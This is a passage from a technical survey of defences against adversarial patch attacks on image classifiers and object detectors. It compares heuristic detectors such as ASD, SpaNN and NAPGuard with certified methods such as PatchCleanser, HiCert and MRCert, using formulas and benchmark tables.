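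Jedi repairs the image but doesn't report an attack. To use it as a detector, Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared the model's output before and after the repair and counted any change as an attack. Used this way, Jedi can't flag a patch that failed to change the output. They also point out that Jedi's published code has two autoencoders, intended for different patch attacks, so a defender has to guess which kind to expect.

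LGS and Jedi both damage some clean pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports an average AP of 92.70 across eleven object detectors for finding people in clean pictures. LGS lowered it to 86.64 and Jedi to 87.86.

*We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) describes two ways to find people hidden from an object detector. One recognizes patches by a distinctive pattern in the Grad-CAM map and filters them out. The other, which doesn't depend on that pattern, starts from small regions and enlarges them, looking for a person whom the object detector finds in a small region but not in the whole picture.

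A later revision combines entropy with guided Grad-CAM, which shows how individual pixels, rather than the cells of a coarse grid, influence the network's output. This should make the detector less likely to mistake foliage for a patch, because a hedge has high entropy but usually has little influence on whether the model detects a person.

### Separating fine and coarse detail

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, address both ordinary patches and patterns that cover a whole garment. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses a wavelet transform, which separates a picture into fine to coarse detail and records where each detail is. When they used a Fourier transform instead, which loses the positions, average precision under a patch attack fell from 88.00 to 55.50, almost exactly the result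 without ASD.

At the finest level, ASD takes each block of 2 by 2 pixels, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, and computes

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c)\qquad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b)\qquad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

These measure the change across the block, down it and along its diagonals. The block's intensity is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a scale from 0 to 1, a smooth block with rows 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, 0.52 has an intensity of 0.02. A patch-like block with rows 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.2 has an intensity of 0.6.

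ASD averages each intensity with those around it, so an isolated edge counts for less than a dense pattern. It marks the areas where the average exceeds 0.17, then repeats the process on a half-size copy of the image to find coarser patterns. After processing up to three image sizes, it combines the marked areas and blurs them.

Blurring at coarse levels can erase a distant person from the picture, so ASD runs the object detector on four versions of it, made with zero to three levels of detail, and merges the boxes. Without merging, AP under attack was 81.46 with two levels and 58.99 with five.

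Zhang and colleagues pair ASD with adversarial training, which trains the object detector on attacked images so that small pixel changes have less effect. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people under attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. AdvPatch is a flat patch, and AdvTshirt is a larger one on a shirt. AdvTexture covers the clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT with four-colour camouflage.

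| Attack | No defence | ASD | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

ASD did well against the shirt patch but poorly against full clothing patterns until Zhang and colleagues added adversarial training. Camouflage was the hardest case, probably because its limited colours keep the contrast low.

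They also used videos of three people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, indoors and outdoors, with 192 frames for each kind. The clothing had been designed to fool an object detector without defences. Without a defence, AP was 0.23 for AdvTexture and 5.94 for AdvCaT. ASD alone raised it to 85.94 and 18.95, and adversarial training alone raised it to 99.01 and 100. Combining the two gave perfect scores, but this is little evidence that ASD itself works on real clothing, because adversarial training had left almost no room for improvement.

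The argument for combining the two also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who avoids strong wavelet detail can make only small pixel changes, which adversarial training handles. But they prove the converse, that small pixel changes produce little detail. A large plain red square changes many pixels a lot and has almost no detail except at its edges. The patches that Bagley and colleagues built from areas of uniform colour would be a useful test if the areas were large enough.

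On an Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card, the full method raised the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. A simpler version without merging took 23.3 milliseconds and reached an AP of 78.91 against AdvPatch. AP for people in clean pictures hardly changed, but a stricter average score fell from 37.4 to 34.9 on a set with many kinds of object.

ASD also blurs bold T-shirt prints, which Zhang and colleagues consider a minor problem because a model rarely needs the print to find the person. Such blurring would matter more for a system that has to read signs.

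### Unusual activity inside the network

Z-Mask, from 2023, compares the network's activity with what is normal for clean pictures. It measures the difference with a z-score, $(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $a$ is the observed value and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value on clean pictures. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of 5 has a z-score of 6, which is very unusual.

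Z-Mask makes one heatmap from the model's early layers and another from its deep layers. Small networks combine them into a mask and a single score for the whole picture, and Z-Mask covers the masked region only if the score is above a threshold. This threshold may be why Z-Mask affects clean pictures less than Jedi does, with an AP of 90.99. The defender needs access to the model's internal layers and must collect statistics on clean pictures again after changing the model.

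Themis, also from 2023, looks for windows in the first layer's output that contain many strongly active cells. It covers each window and raises an alarm if the model's output changes. It requires setting two thresholds and assumes at most one patch per picture.

SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, uses 20 activity thresholds instead of one. It adds up the outputs of the first layer's filters to make one map, then makes a black-and-white version of the map for each threshold, keeping the cells with at least 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the highest value. In each version, the clustering method DBSCAN groups neighbouring cells that form dense areas and discards isolated ones.

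For each version, SpaNN records the number of cells kept, the number of clusters, the average distance between cells in a cluster, and how much that distance varies. This produces four curves with 20 points each, and a small neural network classifies the curves as clean or attacked.

The curves differ because a patch usually changes how quickly cells disappear as the threshold rises. Suppose the highest value in a clean scene is 4 and a patch raises it to 10. At the 50% threshold, the cut-off rises from 2 to 5, so every cell outside the patch disappears. An attacker can adjust a patch to look normal at one threshold, but making it look normal at all 20 thresholds is harder.

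The table shows SpaNN's accuracy on attacks that changed the model's output. The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Pictures | Task | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | Object detection | 90.15% | 95.08% | Not tested |
| Pascal VOC | Object detection | 86.13% | 91.15% | Not tested |
| ImageNet | Classification | 96.66% | 96.64% | 97.33% |
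| CIFAR-10 | Classification | 98.76% | 98.84% | 99.76% |

SpaNN was similarly accurate on attacks that failed, from 84.78% to 99.75%, so it can warn of an attempt before one succeeds. The INRIA figure for one patch is less certain than it looks, because the patch worked on only 66 of the 288 test pictures (about 23%).

In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, each attack used a patch computed for a single picture. SentiNet's pasting test is likely to miss such patches, but SpaNN doesn't depend on whether a patch works on other pictures.

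SpaNN needs labelled examples of clean and attacked pictures, but 2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures were enough. The training attacks had only one patch each. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version on clean pictures alone, using random numbers in place of attacks. Against single unconstrained patches, this version was nearly as accurate as the normal one on INRIA (96.18% versus 97.57%) but less accurate on Pascal VOC (84.17% versus 95.67%).

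SpaNN's main limitation is that a defender has to retrain it for each model and kind of picture. Early layers respond strongly to edges, so high-contrast lettering or a printed logo could plausibly cause false alarms. The clean training pictures should therefore include both. SpaNN's running time grows with the number of thresholds but not with the number of patches. Ten thresholds give most of the accuracy.

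SpaNN only detects whether a picture contains a patch. *Saliuitl* (2025), a related method, does this with a similar set of thresholds, then locates the patch and fills it in.

### Networks that learn what patches look like

Segment and Complete (SAC), from 2022, trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch and then removes them. Adversarial YOLO, from 2021, adds "patch" to the classes of a YOLO object detector. This adds almost no time to detection, but the defender has to retrain the protected model. NAPGuard, from 2024, is a separate object detector with "patch" as its only class. Its training emphasizes the fine, high-frequency detail typical of attacks, and a filter suppresses natural features at inference.

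These three barely affect performance on clean pictures, where their average AP is between 92.68 and 92.70. They have learned what particular patches look like, so they are less likely than an entropy threshold to flag foliage or a shop sign, but they can miss unfamiliar patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* shows how much the training examples matter. The table gives AP for people with AdvCloak, a patch that none of the retraining sets included. A higher AP means a better defence. NAPGuard's designers made the GAP set, and APDE is a newer set with 94 patches from 13 attack methods.

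| Patch finder | As published | Retrained on GAP | Retrained on APDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 63.19 | 71.29 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 18.29 | 21.04 | 22.36 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | Already trained on it | 73.16 |

Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches lowered its AP to 43.85. A small set of real photographs can therefore be worse training data than a varied set of digital images, at least when the test images are also digital.

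A patch's pattern seems to affect NAPGuard's performance more than its outline does. NAPGuard's AP was between 74 and 78 for round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches, but only 52.21 for the rectangular AdvCloak. The researchers instead suggest that NAPGuard has trouble with irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes.

Adversarial YOLO is particularly weak against appearing attacks. When a patch imitates a person, the detector still reports a person instead of a patch. On YOLOv2, AP for these false people was 35.43 without the defence and 35.13 with it (lower is better).

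### Finding patches without examples

PAD, from 2024, also removes patches but needs no training on them. It slides a window over the picture and makes two heatmaps, one for content unrelated to its surroundings and one for areas whose visual texture differs from the rest. It then combines the heatmaps and applies a threshold set for each picture. Segment Anything, a model that can outline almost any object, then draws the exact mask. PAD can also remove harmless stickers and posters, because they too differ from their surroundings.

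NutNet, from 2024, uses an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild only clean pictures. It splits the input into pieces and covers in grey any piece that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. The defender needs clean pictures but no patches. But anything that doesn't appear in those pictures can look like an attack, and the comparison found that NutNet tends to mistake background for patches. NutNet lowered AP on clean pictures to 89.41.

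DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by gradually removing noise. One prompt helps it find the patch and another helps it restore the area. AP on clean pictures fell to 86.55, but the original may do better, because the published code was incomplete and the researchers had to rebuild parts of it.

Covering harmless content doesn't always lower AP. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues show pictures in which Jedi, PAD and NutNet removed faces and shop windows, but the object detector still found the pedestrians. They therefore measure the share of covered pixels that don't belong to a patch. If a mask covers 1,000 pixels and only 400 belong to the patch, the share is 60%. The 600 wrongly covered pixels would be only 0.35% of all 173,056 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture.

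The SATED paper attributes most of these errors to a lack of scene understanding. SATED gives a vision-language model a description of typical patches. The model scans the image for candidates, classifies each by whether it belongs in the scene, and outputs an explanation and the position of each patch. Segment Anything then draws the mask, and an image generator fills the masked area according to a text prompt.

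SATED needs no training, and the same pretrained models can protect different object detectors. In tests with 11 patches on three object detectors, AP with SATED was between 88.1 and 96.7. Against one patch, it raised YOLOv8's AP from 68.5 to 90.6. AP on clean pictures changed by at most half a point.

In a published example, the language model's explanation is partly that the patches look digitally added. A printed patch has natural shadows and folds, so this clue may be missing. SATED was also tested on photographs and videos of physical patches, and those results are better evidence for a camera system than the INRIA results. Running three large models on every picture is likely too slow for many live cameras.

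Hiding attacks are difficult for SentiNet because the object detector reports no box for the hidden object. Detectors normally report only boxes above a confidence threshold, such as 0.5. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that a hidden person usually still produces a box with very low confidence. Their method, APEX, helps by searching all boxes down to a confidence of 0.1 or below.

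Searching inside these boxes also makes a small patch stand out more. A 20 by 20 patch covers 0.23% of a 416 by 416 picture but 4% of a 100 by 100 box. This helps with patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background, because the rest of the picture can hide their signs.

Inside each box, APEX makes one heatmap of areas that remain unusual after blurring and another of abrupt edges. It combines the heatmaps, uses Segment Anything to outline the patch, and fills it in. The method depends on the low-confidence box still being present. APEX would search in the wrong place if an attack pushed the confidence almost to zero or if the patch were far from the object.

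### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Attackers can make a patch look like a dog, a flower or a cartoon. Instead of changing pixels directly, they search for an input to an image generator that produces a natural-looking picture and also fools the object detector:

$$\min_z\; L\big(G(z)\big)$$

$G$ is the generator, $z$ is its input, and $L$ is small when the attack works. The generator tends to produce ordinary-looking pictures, which lack much of the harsh noise that some patch detectors look for.

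Researchers disagree about which statistics of naturalistic patches remain unusual. The Jedi paper argues that even these patches have high entropy, while the NAPGuard paper argues that their fine detail closely resembles the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and other patches. It suggests that trained patch finders fail because naturalistic patches differ overall from the ones used in training. One noisy pattern made against YOLOv2 was also unlike the others, and it too evaded NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO. This supports the explanation and means that training on more varied patches should help.

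More training won't solve every case, because many people wear shirts with dogs on them, and a patch finder trained to flag dog pictures will flag those harmless shirts. A language model may also classify a printed dog as a normal part of a shirt.

Making a patch look natural can weaken the attack. In tests by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, a patch resembling a princess worked on 22.9% of the INRIA pictures, compared with 80.9% for an unconstrained patch. Some of this gap may come from their use of a ready-made princess patch, which its makers may not have designed for YOLOv2. Zhang and colleagues tested five naturalistic patches against ASD with adversarial training, and AP stayed between 89.62 and 92.67, but they had not redesigned the patches to evade ASD.

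### Successors to SentiNet

In Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues keep SentiNet's pasting test, which can separate a harmless dog picture from an adversarial one that looks similar because it tests what the region does to the network. They change how the region is found. Searching for the single most salient pixel is unreliable because an ordinary feature can also produce one very high value, so they first average the saliency map over small areas. A 3 by 3 area with one pixel at 100 and the rest at 0 averages about 11, while a patch area with values of 40 throughout averages 40.

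This should help when the patch has dense saliency, but it still depends on the patch working in other pictures. That is a serious limit in face recognition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that universal patterns are hard to optimize and succeed less often than patterns made for one input.

TaintRadar (2021) is meant to fix this. Instead of pasting the influential region into other pictures, it removes the region and checks how far the predicted label falls in the network's ranking. A label that depends on a patch should fall much further than one that the rest of the object supports. Because the pattern doesn't have to work on other people's faces, TaintRadar can reportedly catch adversarial eyeglass frames. It also doesn't require retraining the protected network.

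The change can cause a different kind of false alarm. If a small bird is the only evidence for the label "bird", removing it will also make the confidence in that label fall sharply, so the detector may flag the bird as a patch, whereas SentiNet's pasting test would not.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, a method for vehicle cameras that makes a saliency map only when the video is inconsistent over half a second. ADAV adds up the saliency inside a square of 20 by 20 pixels, which it moves across the map five pixels at a time, and covers every square whose total is above a threshold with a neutral colour. A sudden but harmless change on the road could set off the consistency check, but the small squares limit how much of the picture ADAV then covers by mistake.

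### Choosing by task, data, access and speed

Z-Mask and SpaNN need access to the protected model's internals, so a defender without that access can't use them. A defender who needs the original image as evidence should save it before any method covers or repaints part of it. Where the table gives no measured time, the speed is an estimate from the method's steps or a designer's description.

| Patch detector | Main task | Needed beforehand | Access to the protected model | Speed | Response |
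|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Classification, object detection | Threshold | None | Simple image processing | Smooths |
| Jedi | Classification, object detection | Clean statistics, trained autoencoder | None to repair; outputs for an alarm | Slower than SpaNN with few thresholds | Fills in |
| ASD with adversarial training | Object detection, including patterned clothing | A robust replacement model | Replaces the model | 56.8 ms per picture, including the model | Blurs |
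| Z-Mask | Object detection | Activity on clean pictures | Internal layers | May run the model twice | Covers |
| SpaNN | Classification, object detection | Clean and attacked pictures | First layer | Close to NAPGuard with ten thresholds or fewer | Alarm only |
| SAC, NAPGuard | Object detection | Many varied patches | None | One extra network; NAPGuard is fast | Removes (SAC), reports boxes (NAPGuard) |
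| Adversarial YOLO | Object detection with YOLO | Many varied patches | Retrains the model | Almost no extra time | Reports the patch |
| NutNet | Object detection | Clean pictures | None | Designed for real time | Covers |
| PAD, DIFFender | Object detection | Large pretrained models | None | Probably slow | Covers (PAD), repaints (DIFFender) |
| APEX | Object detection | Pretrained models | Low-confidence boxes | Several steps per box | Fills in |
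| SATED | Object detection, pixel labelling | Large pretrained models | None | Probably too slow for many live cameras | Explains and repaints |
| Region growing (Liang, Li and Huang) | Finding hidden people | No known patches | Outputs on many regions | Many extra runs | Alarm |
| Jujutsu | Classification | Clean pictures for pasting | Gradients | Several extra runs | Alarm, then repair |
| TaintRadar | Classification, face recognition | No extra training | Saliency and label ranking | Several extra runs | Alarm |

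## Detectors with a mathematical guarantee

SentiNet and the other patch detectors rely on traits that most patches share, so a patch without those traits may get past them. Certified detection doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. In the most common form, the defender covers each possible patch location in turn and checks whether the model's label changes. For many images, the defender can then prove that no patch up to a stated size can cause an undetected error, even if the attacker knows the model and the detector completely.

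### An alarm or the right answer

Each proof covers one clean picture and every version of it an attacker could make by replacing the pixels in one region. Certified detection guarantees an alarm for any of these versions that gets a wrong label, while certified recovery guarantees that they all still get the right one.

Recovering the correct label is harder to guarantee than detecting an attack, and not every system needs it. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) argues that a driver-assistance system should warn the driver about a suspicious image instead of guessing what it shows. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) objects that an attacker can then trigger the warning at will, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

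Both guarantees require the defender to know the maximum patch size and the number of patches. They usually also require the model to label the clean picture correctly. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures that the model gets right and the defender can certify. It estimates how often the guarantee will hold for similar pictures. It doesn't show whether the guarantee holds for a particular new picture from a camera, because that picture has no label to check against.

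### Why masking exposes a patch

Suppose a defender has a set of masks, and at least one of them completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it. Suppose also that the model $f$ gives the right label $y$ to every masked version of the clean picture $x$. An attacker adds a patch, which produces a picture $x'$ with a wrong label. Some mask $M$ hides that patch. The two pictures differ only under the mask, so their masked versions $x'_M$ and $x_M$ are identical, and

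$$f(x'_M)=f(x_M)=y\neq f(x')$$

The defender raises an alarm whenever a masked version gets a different label from the full picture, which catches this attack. This holds for any pattern, including one computed for a single picture.

Moving a 32 by 32 mask over a 224 by 224 picture one pixel at a time would take 193 × 193 = 37,249 model runs. PatchCleanser uses larger masks that are further apart. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks in each direction, the stride $s$ (the step from one mask to the next) and the mask width $m$ are

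$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil\qquad\qquad m=p+s-1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With PatchCleanser's usual six masks in each direction, $s$ is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and $m$ is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back to fit inside the picture. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so it hides any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32. A patch that starts at pixel 33 extends past the first mask, but the second mask starts at the same pixel and hides it.

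Using the same spacing from top to bottom gives 36 masks, each covering 8.2% of the picture, or four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks saves time, but each must be larger, which makes it harder for the model to recognize the rest of the picture.

### PatchCleanser's second round

A disagreement shows that something may be wrong, but not which label is right. The majority can be wrong, since most masks leave the patch visible. PatchCleanser settles the question with a second round of masking:

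1. If all 36 masked pictures get the same label, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all 36 of these doubly masked pictures get the same label, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

The guarantee holds if the model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. The proof checks that none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

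- **Step 1:** The mask that hides the patch gives the right label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- **Step 2:** Whatever the first mask is, one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right label. If all the labels agree, they must therefore be right.
- **Step 3:** If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch disagrees with it. Every second mask added to that one also gives the right label, so step 2 would already have returned it. PatchCleanser therefore reaches step 3 only when the majority is right.

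A clean picture takes 36 model runs if the prediction is the same under every mask. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds 36 more, up to 1,296 in the worst case. Skipping repeated combinations reduces the maximum to 666 (36 single masks and 630 different pairs). Certifying a test picture requires checking all 666 combinations.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model. Its certified accuracy is 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the picture (about 32 by 32 pixels). The team trained the model on pictures with random areas covered to help it cope with the masks.

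### Limiting how far a patch can reach

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) changes the network instead. Each value in a convolutional network's last feature map depends on an area of the picture called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this field is 483 pixels wide, more than the whole picture, so a small patch can affect most of the map. The network then averages the map, which lets a few very large values decide the label. In one test, a patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of wrong local predictions by only 24.5 percentage points, but 99.9% of the final labels were wrong.

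PatchGuard uses a network with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. If the fields are $r$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, a patch of width $p$ can affect at most this many positions in each direction:

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

With receptive fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions in each direction, or 36 of the map's 676 positions (about 5%).

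For each label, PatchGuard finds the 6 by 6 window with the most evidence for it, deletes that window and adds up the remaining evidence. If the clean part of the picture contains evidence $t$ for a wrong label and the attacker adds $e$, the deleted window contains at least $e$, because it is the strongest one, so at most $t$ remains. The right label can lose the evidence in two windows, the one the attacker covers and the one PatchGuard deletes. If the right label still has more evidence than every wrong label for every possible patch position, PatchGuard can certify the picture.

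This takes only one run of the network, about 44 milliseconds per picture in PatchCleanser's comparison. But a network that sees only small areas is less accurate. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture, clean accuracy is 54.6% and certified accuracy is 26.0%. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines the two approaches by applying PatchCleanser's double masking to feature maps as well as to pictures, which lets the defender trade some robustness for speed.

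### Alarms with vision transformers

PatchCensor applies the one-mask argument to vision transformers. It stops the rest of the network from attending to the tokens for part of the picture, instead of painting over that part. Transformers cope well with missing tokens, so PatchCensor needs no extra training. Huang and colleagues report 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 67.1% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the picture. ViP, a similar method built on a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, reaches 74.6%.

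The size of the tokens limits how precisely the defender can mask. A 1% patch, 22 pixels wide, can touch three 16-pixel tokens in each direction, and so can a 2% patch, 32 pixels wide. This explains why both methods have the same certified accuracy for 1% patches as for 2% patches.

An attacker can still disrupt a system like this by setting off its alarm, without changing any label. Masked predictions disagree whenever a patch has an effect that a mask removes, so the alarm goes off in the same cases where a recovery method would have to correct the label. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by running two recovery methods and raising an alarm when their answers differ. The first is a slightly modified PatchCleanser, which also raises an alarm whenever it reaches step 3. The second classifies many small pieces of the picture separately and takes a vote. If the vote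 is 5 to 0 and a patch can touch at most two pieces, the attacker can only reduce it to 3 to 2.

When both of CrossCert's methods certify the same label, no patch within the limit can change the label or cause an alarm. CrossCert achieves this for 44.7% of ImageNet images with 1% patches, 39.5% with 2% and 35.5% with 3%. This suits systems where an unnecessary stop is dangerous or expensive. Its certified accuracy for detection alone is 63.2% with 2% patches, lower than ViP's.

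### HiCert's extra alarms

The one-mask argument fails if a mask makes the model mislabel the clean picture. In one example, a model classifies a 50 km/h sign correctly, but labels it 100 km/h under some masks. An attacker who puts a patch under one of those masks may be able to make the model label every version of the picture 100 km/h, leaving no disagreement between labels to detect.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiCert, which can certify some of these pictures. It requires the model's confidence to be below a threshold $\tau$ whenever masking the clean picture produces a wrong label. It also raises an alarm when the model's confidence on any masked version is below $\tau$, even if the labels agree.

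The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch. If the clean picture gets the right label under that mask, the label differs from the attacker's and sets off the alarm. If it gets a wrong label, the confidence is below $\tau$, and the attacker can't raise it because the patch is hidden, so the alarm goes off even if that label matches the attacker's.

The table compares HiCert with the plain one-mask rule on ImageNet, using the same model and a 32-pixel patch. The first two columns are shares of all the pictures.

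| Rule | Certified accuracy | Certified, with no alarm on the clean picture | False alarms on correctly labelled clean pictures | Mislabelled clean pictures with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask rule | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.5$ | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.8$ | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 6.1% |

The 82.0% is close to the model's clean accuracy of 82.5%, but nearly half of it consists of pictures that set off the alarm even without a patch. A detector that always raised an alarm could certify everything. The second column is more useful to someone running the system, and HiCert does worse there than the plain rule. Its extra alarms catch many of the model's ordinary mistakes, though, so HiCert makes most sense where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, such as at a security checkpoint.

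HiCert also covers pictures that the model mislabels even without a patch. PatchCensor and ViP guarantee only that an alarm goes off when a patch changes the label. If the model already mislabels a cliff warning as a "no limit" sign but an alarm goes off, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and prevents the alarm.

HiCert also reports attacks on the pictures that the plain rule couldn't certify. With a 32-pixel patch, the attacks succeeded on almost all of these pictures from ImageNet and on more than a quarter of those showing German road signs. A missing certificate can therefore mean a real weakness.

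### Certificates for pictures that may already have a patch

When a camera is in use, no one knows in advance whether a picture is clean. PatchCleanser can recover the right label from a patched picture, but it can't certify that label. Certification requires the model to give the same label under every pair of masks, and after a successful attack the label changes when a mask hides the patch.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) certifies an input by proving that the model's answer would stay the same if someone replaced any one region of the input with anything else. If the input contains one patch, replacing that patch with the original pixels restores the clean picture, so the proof covers the clean picture too. The model must therefore give the same answer for both, although that answer could still be wrong.

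The proof also has to allow for someone adding a second patch, so MRCert uses up to four masks at once. It first tests the input with two masks. If the labels disagree, it looks for one mask that keeps the label stable under any two further masks, which suggests that there is one patch and that this mask hides it. MRCert then adds a fourth mask to check whether the answer would stay the same if there were another patch.

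The table shows MRCert's results on ImageNet. The last column comes from a real attack on 500 pictures and counts only the patched pictures that fooled the unprotected model.

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean picture and all its patched versions certified | Patched pictures certified after a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
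| 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE certified none of the patched pictures in that test, but its certified accuracy on clean pictures was 53.4% for 32-pixel patches. MRCert's results drop for larger patches, as one would expect when four masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide up to a third of the picture.

### When the camera moves closer

Halving the camera's distance to a sticker quadruples the sticker's area in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-centimetre sticker is 32 pixels wide at 6.25 metres and 64 pixels wide at about 3.1 metres, so its area grows from 1,024 to 4,096 pixels.

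The masks calculated for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, so they can hide the larger sticker only in the 36 of 25,921 possible positions where it lines up exactly with a mask. The defender therefore has to choose the shortest distance that matters and set the limit for that distance. The table shows the effect on PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

| Largest patch | Share of the picture | Shortest distance for the 20 cm sticker | Mask width | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
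|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 6.25 m | 64 pixels | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 3.1 m | 90 pixels | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 1.8 m | 130 pixels | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy stays above 80% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly show how much of the guarantee is gone. Setting the limit too high is still safer than setting it too low, because too high a limit only reduces the number of pictures the defender can certify.

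If the system crops each sign and resizes it to a standard size, distance matters less and the limit on patch size becomes a share of the sign. A 32-pixel patch is one-seventh of the picture's width, or about 11 centimetres on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the picture. HiCert's certified accuracy of 91.7% on German road signs at $\tau=0.8$ is for patches of that relative size, so it doesn't cover the poster that Eykholt and colleagues put over an entire stop sign.

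### Tilted, narrow and separate patches

Turning a square patch away from the camera makes it narrower, so the same mask usually still hides it, but rotating it in the picture plane can make it too wide for the mask. At 45 degrees, a 32-pixel square is 32 × √2 ≈ 45.3 pixels wide, so the defender should set the limit at 46.

Long, narrow stickers are harder to cover because a strip with only 1% of the picture's pixels can reach from one side to the other. PatchCleanser can cover every upright rectangle of that area with masks based on six shapes. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all such rectangles.

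Separate patches can defeat a single mask. If each patch can fool the model alone, as in SentiNet's test with two toaster patches, the model is still fooled when one is hidden, and the masked labels may all agree on "toaster". The defender has to apply two masks at once, and 36 masks make 630 pairs in the first round alone. In the same test, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% patch, which covers the same total area. In MRCert's experiments, neither PatchCURE nor the voting method from CrossCert could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. A single mask can still cover several small stickers if they all fit inside one square within the size limit.

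The proofs also assume that nothing outside the patch changes. A real sticker can cast a shadow or reflect light onto the object around it, and a bright one can make the camera darken the whole picture. Even with the sticker masked, the photograph then differs from a masked photograph of the clean scene. The proof would still work for a hypothetical clean picture with the same shadow and exposure, but the defender has never checked that picture. Testing clean scenes at several exposures would show whether their certificates are sensitive to such changes.

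When a patch breaks one of these assumptions, the guarantee no longer applies, but the detector may still raise an alarm. A mask that hides only part of an oversized patch can weaken the attack enough to restore the right label. Researchers have to measure how often this happens, as they would for an uncertified detector.

All these proofs apply to classifiers that assign one label to the whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's method to classifiers that assign several labels, and DetectorGuard provides a guarantee against hiding attacks on object detectors.

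### What certification costs

The table shows results on ImageNet for patches covering about 2% of the picture. The methods use different base models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What it guarantees | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Right label | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Right label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCensor | Alarm if the label changes | 81.8% | 67.1% |
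| ViP | Alarm if the label changes | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| CrossCert | Alarm if the label changes | 81.8% | 63.2% |
| CrossCert | Right label and no alarm | 81.8% | 39.5% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.5$ | Alarm if the label is wrong | 82.5% | 77.9% |
| MRCert | Right label | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| MRCert | Right label, with a certificate even for patched inputs | 81.3% | 15.6% |

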